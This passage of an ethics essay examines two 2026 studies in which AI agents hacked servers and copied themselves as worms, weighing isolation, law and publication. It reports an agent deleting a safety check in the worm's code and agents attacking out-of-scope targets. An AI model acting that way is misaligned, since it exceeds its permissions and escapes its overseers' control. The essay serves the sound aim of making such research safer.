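### Rules for malware experiments

Paxson and his co-authors on GQ, a system for running captured malware, complained in 2011 that researchers often treated isolation superficially or ignored it. A survey by Rossow, Dietrich and colleagues (2012), *Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments*, supported them. Of the 36 papers it examined, all based on running malware, 71% described no safety precautions. Papers at the leading conferences had most of the same problems as the rest. The survey counted only what the papers described, so some teams may have taken precautions without mentioning them, but readers cannot judge those precautions.

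Rossow and colleagues recommend that researchers isolate the malware, explain how they did it and ideally report any breach. They also want papers to name the malware and the system it ran on, describe the network connection and analyse errors. They suggest that researchers consider allowing internet access to make experiments realistic.

The worm study follows the safety rule well, because it describes its isolation in detail and reports a weakness the team found afterwards. It is less transparent, because it withholds the name of its language model and much of the design. However, the guidelines were written for malware that criminals had already released, so naming that malware revealed little. Their advice on internet access also suits bots much better than worms.

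Leading security conferences such as USENIX Security ask authors to address the ethics of risky work and can reject papers on ethical grounds. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* cites USENIX Security's 2026 rules as an example of the standards it follows. Its ethics discussion covers who is affected, the benefits and harms, the precautions, and why the team thought the research was justified.

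Conference reviewers see a paper only after the experiment is over, so they cannot prevent an accident. In this case they could not control the paper's release either, because the team posted it online during peer review. Universities and funders are better placed to intervene because they can set conditions before anyone runs a worm.

### US and UK law

A jury convicted Morris under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. On appeal, he argued that he had not intended to cause damage. The Second Circuit ruled that prosecutors had to prove only that he had intended to access the computers without authorisation. He also argued that he had merely exceeded his permission, because he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The court rejected this too, partly because he had designed the worm to reach machines where he had no account. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community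 service and a fine of $10,050.

US law punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation and cause damage and loss, even if they did not intend the damage. Good motives are therefore no defence for releasing a worm on other people's machines.

Researchers who run a worm on their own range have authorised the access themselves. US law is less clear about an accidental escape, because the worm would enter other computers without permission but the researchers would not have intended it to. Congress chose the word "intentionally" in 1986 to exclude mistaken and careless access. Criminal law may therefore do little to deter researchers from isolating a worm carelessly, although victims might still be able to sue.

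Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 prohibits unauthorised access to computers. It also covers people who recklessly impair a computer through an act they know to be unauthorised. Under this rule, a researcher who ran a worm knowing that it could escape the range could be at more risk than one who had not noticed the fault.

The British act also makes it an offence to supply a program believing that someone is likely to use it for a computer crime. This could affect anyone who publishes a working worm. Giving the code only to vetted defenders is safer both legally and practically. The worm study was led from Canada, which has its own laws, and the team says it complied with the applicable laws.

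### Whether the threat is near

The worm's developers based their case for building and publishing it on roughly four premises:

- Attackers will soon be able to build such worms.
- Only a working example can settle whether they are possible.
- Researchers can keep the work isolated.
- Publication helps defenders more than attackers.

None of the outside experts quoted in the main news reports objected to building or publishing the worm. Bob Hutchins, who teaches AI strategy at Lipscomb University, told Live Science that studying a threat in a controlled setting before criminals build it is exactly what academics should do. The sceptics mostly doubted that the worm would work outside the laboratory.

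Nicolas Papernot, who led the team, says in the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* that his group had to understand the threat before "bad actors" did, and that others are known to be working on similar projects privately. He gives no evidence for this, but a public project supports his claim. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), by Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, reported in May that freely available models could break into a server, copy themselves onto it and start running there. The best open-weight model tested succeeded in 16 of the 48 runs in which it did not refuse the task.

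Dan Lahav, the chief executive of Irregular, thinks such results may not carry over to the real world because AI systems are clumsy and do strange things that can set off security defences (*Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer 'worms' with AI*, The Star, 2026, reprinted from the New York Times). When he said this, however, agents in his own company's tests had broken into real organisations, at least two of which had not noticed. Breaking into a poorly protected system is much easier than spreading through a defended network, so Lahav may still be right about worms.

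Lahav also expects AI to improve, and the Palisade results suggest that it is improving fast. On the same task, Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) succeeded in 6% of runs and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in 81%. These models copied a smaller open model because they had no access to their own files. The targets were also easy, each with one flaw and no defences. The premise is therefore plausible for weakly protected networks but uncertain for others.

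### Whether only a working worm can settle the question

Earlier evaluations had judged small open-weight models too weak to pose a serious cyber threat. The worm's developers suspected that this judgment was wrong and that governments were relying on it. A working worm is harder to dismiss than an argument that one should be possible.

One objection to building a worm is that researchers had already tested its parts. According to Air and colleagues, an earlier study found that an open model copied itself in 70% of attempts when given access to the target. Other studies had shown agents breaking into networks. Someone could have concluded from these findings that a worm was feasible, without building one.

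But results for the separate parts can be misleading about the whole system. In the Palisade tests, Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs but produced a working copy in only two. The whole system can also do better than those results would lead one to expect. Fewer than half of the worm's attempts on FakeCorp succeeded, yet it captured 70% of the hosts because its copies kept trying.

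The case for building a self-propagating worm is strongest for the first working example, and the FakeCorp worm was arguably not the first. The University of Toronto says its researchers are believed to be the first to show that public models can power a worm that adapts as it spreads. But a month earlier, Air and colleagues had shown a model copying itself across three machines in turn, using a different kind of attack on each. The Toronto study added a worm that chose its own targets on a larger network. That finding is useful, but once researchers have shown that such worms are possible, each further one needs a more specific justification.

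### Substitutes for a full worm

Testing replication separately from intrusion is the simplest way to avoid creating a worm. One agent tries to break in, and another receives a password and tries to install a copy. If the two stages don't affect each other, their success rates can be multiplied:

chance of spreading to a host = chance of capturing it × chance of copying to a captured host

The FakeCorp data suggest that testing the copying step separately can give roughly the same result as the full experiment. When the researchers gave the agent administrator passwords on five hosts, it started an ordinary copy in 94% of attempts. In the full experiment, where it had to break in first, it started one on 88% of captured hosts. The comparison is rough because the two sets of hosts differed.

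Separate tests cannot show how copies affect one another when they share passwords or retry hosts that an earlier copy failed to capture. To study this, researchers could have each agent leave a small, harmless file on a captured host instead of a copy of itself. A controller outside the range checks for the file and starts a new agent that works through the captured host. The attack still spreads from host to host, but no self-copying program exists inside the range. An agent that escaped could still do damage, but it could not multiply unless the controller started more agents or the agent wrote replication code itself.

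The controller could also imitate failed copies by starting a new agent after a random 88% of captures. This would probably reproduce the worm's spread quite closely, but it would not show why copying fails on particular machines.

One important result was that the FakeCorp agent sometimes edited the worm's own code and deleted a safety check. An experiment that used a marker instead of the code could not have shown this. Researchers could look for that behaviour on a single pair of machines, without releasing a worm on a whole network.

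In most of Air and colleagues' experiments, agents made real copies of themselves, but the chain of copies could not continue without the researchers. After an agent had copied itself to a new machine, the researchers saved that machine's state and started the next attack themselves. They used a fully automatic chain only to check that the results did not depend on these manual steps.

Researchers could sensibly test the parts first, then use markers, and build a complete worm only if an important question remains. The worm's developers might reply, perhaps rightly, that policymakers would have ignored such a simulation. But persuading people is a different purpose from measurement, and one small demonstration might have been enough to persuade them.

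### Whether the work can be kept isolated

The FakeCorp researchers saw no breach in 15 runs, and their layers of isolation stopped the agent when it tried to attack forbidden addresses. This is good evidence that careful researchers can run such an experiment safely, but it doesn't show that they always will. Fifteen runs are too few to rule out rare failures, and the 2026 incidents involved professional testers who believed their environments were closed.

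The size of a possible accident matters as well as its probability. If an ordinary agent escapes the range in one run out of 10,000 and attacks one outside company each time, 10,000 runs would lead to about one victim. If a worm escaped at the same rate and infected 1,000 outside machines each time, the same number of runs would lead to about 1,000 infected machines. An escape rate that is acceptable for ordinary agents may therefore be too high for worms.

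The researchers can reply that their worm was slow, easy to detect and unable to find new flaws, so an escape would probably have infected few machines. It also needed a powerful GPU or a connection to one. These limits are real, but some would disappear in a similar experiment with a better model. An air gap would still help and should be practical with an open-weight model.

### Whether publication helps defenders more

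When researchers find a flaw in a product, they normally tell its maker and wait for a fix before publishing. The team couldn't do this because no single fix would stop the worm, so they told Canadian authorities instead. Waiting longer to publish would also have achieved less than usual, because no fix was coming.

Publication may do little for defenders if they lack money or time rather than information. Gary McGraw, who heads the non-profit Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, told Goldman that most security professionals already know what to do but don't have the money. Ari Herbert-Voss, chief executive of the security company RunSybil, said that most organisations have more vulnerabilities than they can realistically fix. A hospital may need years to replace old equipment, and attackers can use a new idea against it immediately.

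The paper gives defenders some technical help. The worm left recognisable traces, such as reused passwords and unusual network connections, which monitoring software could look for. But the researchers concede that a real attacker could avoid leaving such traces.

The better argument for publication is that it can change priorities. McGraw compared the study to the Morris worm as a wake-up call and hoped it would persuade more companies to pay for repairs. David Lie, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, says in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* that the study is a reason to develop countermeasures sooner. AI can help because it can repair weaknesses as well as find them. Lie also told the New York Times that defenders need wider access to the best models. He was not on the team, but he works at the same university and gave feedback on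 the paper.

Private briefings could have warned governments without telling criminals anything, but they would not have reached most of the companies and researchers who need to prepare. On its website, the team says that keeping the findings secret "would be unethical", because others are probably doing similar work.

Whether publication helps defenders more than attackers depends on what the researchers publish. The news that such a worm is possible helps both sides, and it was already largely public after the Palisade study. Working code would help attackers much more, because it would save them months of engineering, while most defenders would have no use for it. The argument for publishing therefore supports announcing the result but not releasing the worm.

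### What the worm's developers held back

The Toronto team roughly followed this course. Before the release, it sought advice from several university offices and told several Canadian government bodies about the threat. The paper discusses the ethics before its introduction. It withholds the language model's name, parts of the agent's decision process and details of the team's tools. Only the team has access to the code, but in June it was working with the university on a way for vetted researchers to request access. The team also promised to release the FakeCorp test environment and document its isolation methods when the paper is formally published.

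The researchers limited the worm itself by giving it no means of hiding, which reduced both the harm from an escape and the code's value to criminals. But they also made it resilient. Its copies shared computing power so that the rest could keep running if some were shut down, and they could reinfect cleaned hosts. The team may have needed this resilience to show that a worm could sustain itself, but it makes an accident harder to stop, so it deserved a separate justification.

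The consultations were a useful check, but neither the university nor the government was entirely impartial. The university promoted the study as an example of its strengths, and part of the funding came from a grant in partnership with Defence Research and Development Canada, a government agency, and ServiceNow, a software company that employs one of the researchers. Although these interests do not show that anyone gave bad advice, they support the researchers' own recommendation that independent experts review the isolation of such experiments separately from the science.

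### Palisade's open release

Air and colleagues, by contrast, published their code, prompts, set-up scripts and records of the runs, and named every model they tested, so anyone can check their results or repeat the experiment. The paper's main text does not discuss the ethics of the work or explain why they released everything.

Several facts make this release less dangerous than publishing the Toronto worm would be. The agents used general-purpose harnesses, most of which were already public. Each target had one simple flaw and stored login details where an intruder could find them, which real web applications rarely do. The researchers also told the agents which machine to attack, so the code does not find vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs. They think finding such servers is probably the main obstacle to these attacks in the real world.

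The way the researchers ran the automatic chain is harder to defend. They rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave the agent on the first machine a single prompt. It broke into the second machine and started a copy of itself there, that copy attacked the third, and so on. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers ended it when the last copy was running.

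The machines communicated over the public Internet. The only barrier the paper describes is the prompt, which named the target to keep the agents within scope. This was a weak safeguard for a program that could copy itself, because agents in other 2026 tests attacked outsiders despite instructions about scope. The need for a large GPU would have limited an escape but would not have stopped an agent from breaking into the wrong machine.

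The demonstration was meant to confirm that the chain worked beyond a set of containers on one server. Four virtual machines on a closed network could have shown almost the same thing. Running the demonstration across three continents made the result more striking, but distance has little effect on whether an agent can exploit a flaw.

### Withheld detail and replication

Withholding code makes research harder to evaluate, especially in the Toronto study. The team attributes the worm's success mainly to a well-designed harness that made up for a small model's lack of knowledge, but it did not release the harness. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the success came from the model's reasoning and how much from tools that people had written for it. This also makes the threat harder to forecast, because a worm that depends on months of expert engineering is a less immediate threat than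 one that anybody can assemble.

Publishing detailed results carries much less risk and can still expose mistakes, such as the paper's overstated share of captured hosts.

Withholding the model's name probably offers little protection. Palisade has already named models of a similar size that can hack and copy themselves, and an attacker could try several. The name would help researchers check whether a result depends on one model. Withholding the harness makes more sense, because publishing it would save an attacker substantial work.

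Vetted access could allow some replication, but every researcher who receives the code might leak it or run it carelessly. A safer option is for outside researchers to bring their own network to Toronto and watch the team run the worm on it. They could choose the hosts, add some with no known weaknesses, and check the results with their own software. This would test the main claims without sending the code anywhere. Rebuilding the worm from scratch would be a more independent test, but it would create a second worm to guard.

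The Toronto researchers want the field to agree on what to withhold and who should get access, drawing on biosecurity reviews and the rules for disclosing software flaws. They report that they had to create procedures for their own project because none existed for such research. For now each group decides for itself, and two groups that published within four weeks of each other made opposite decisions about their code.
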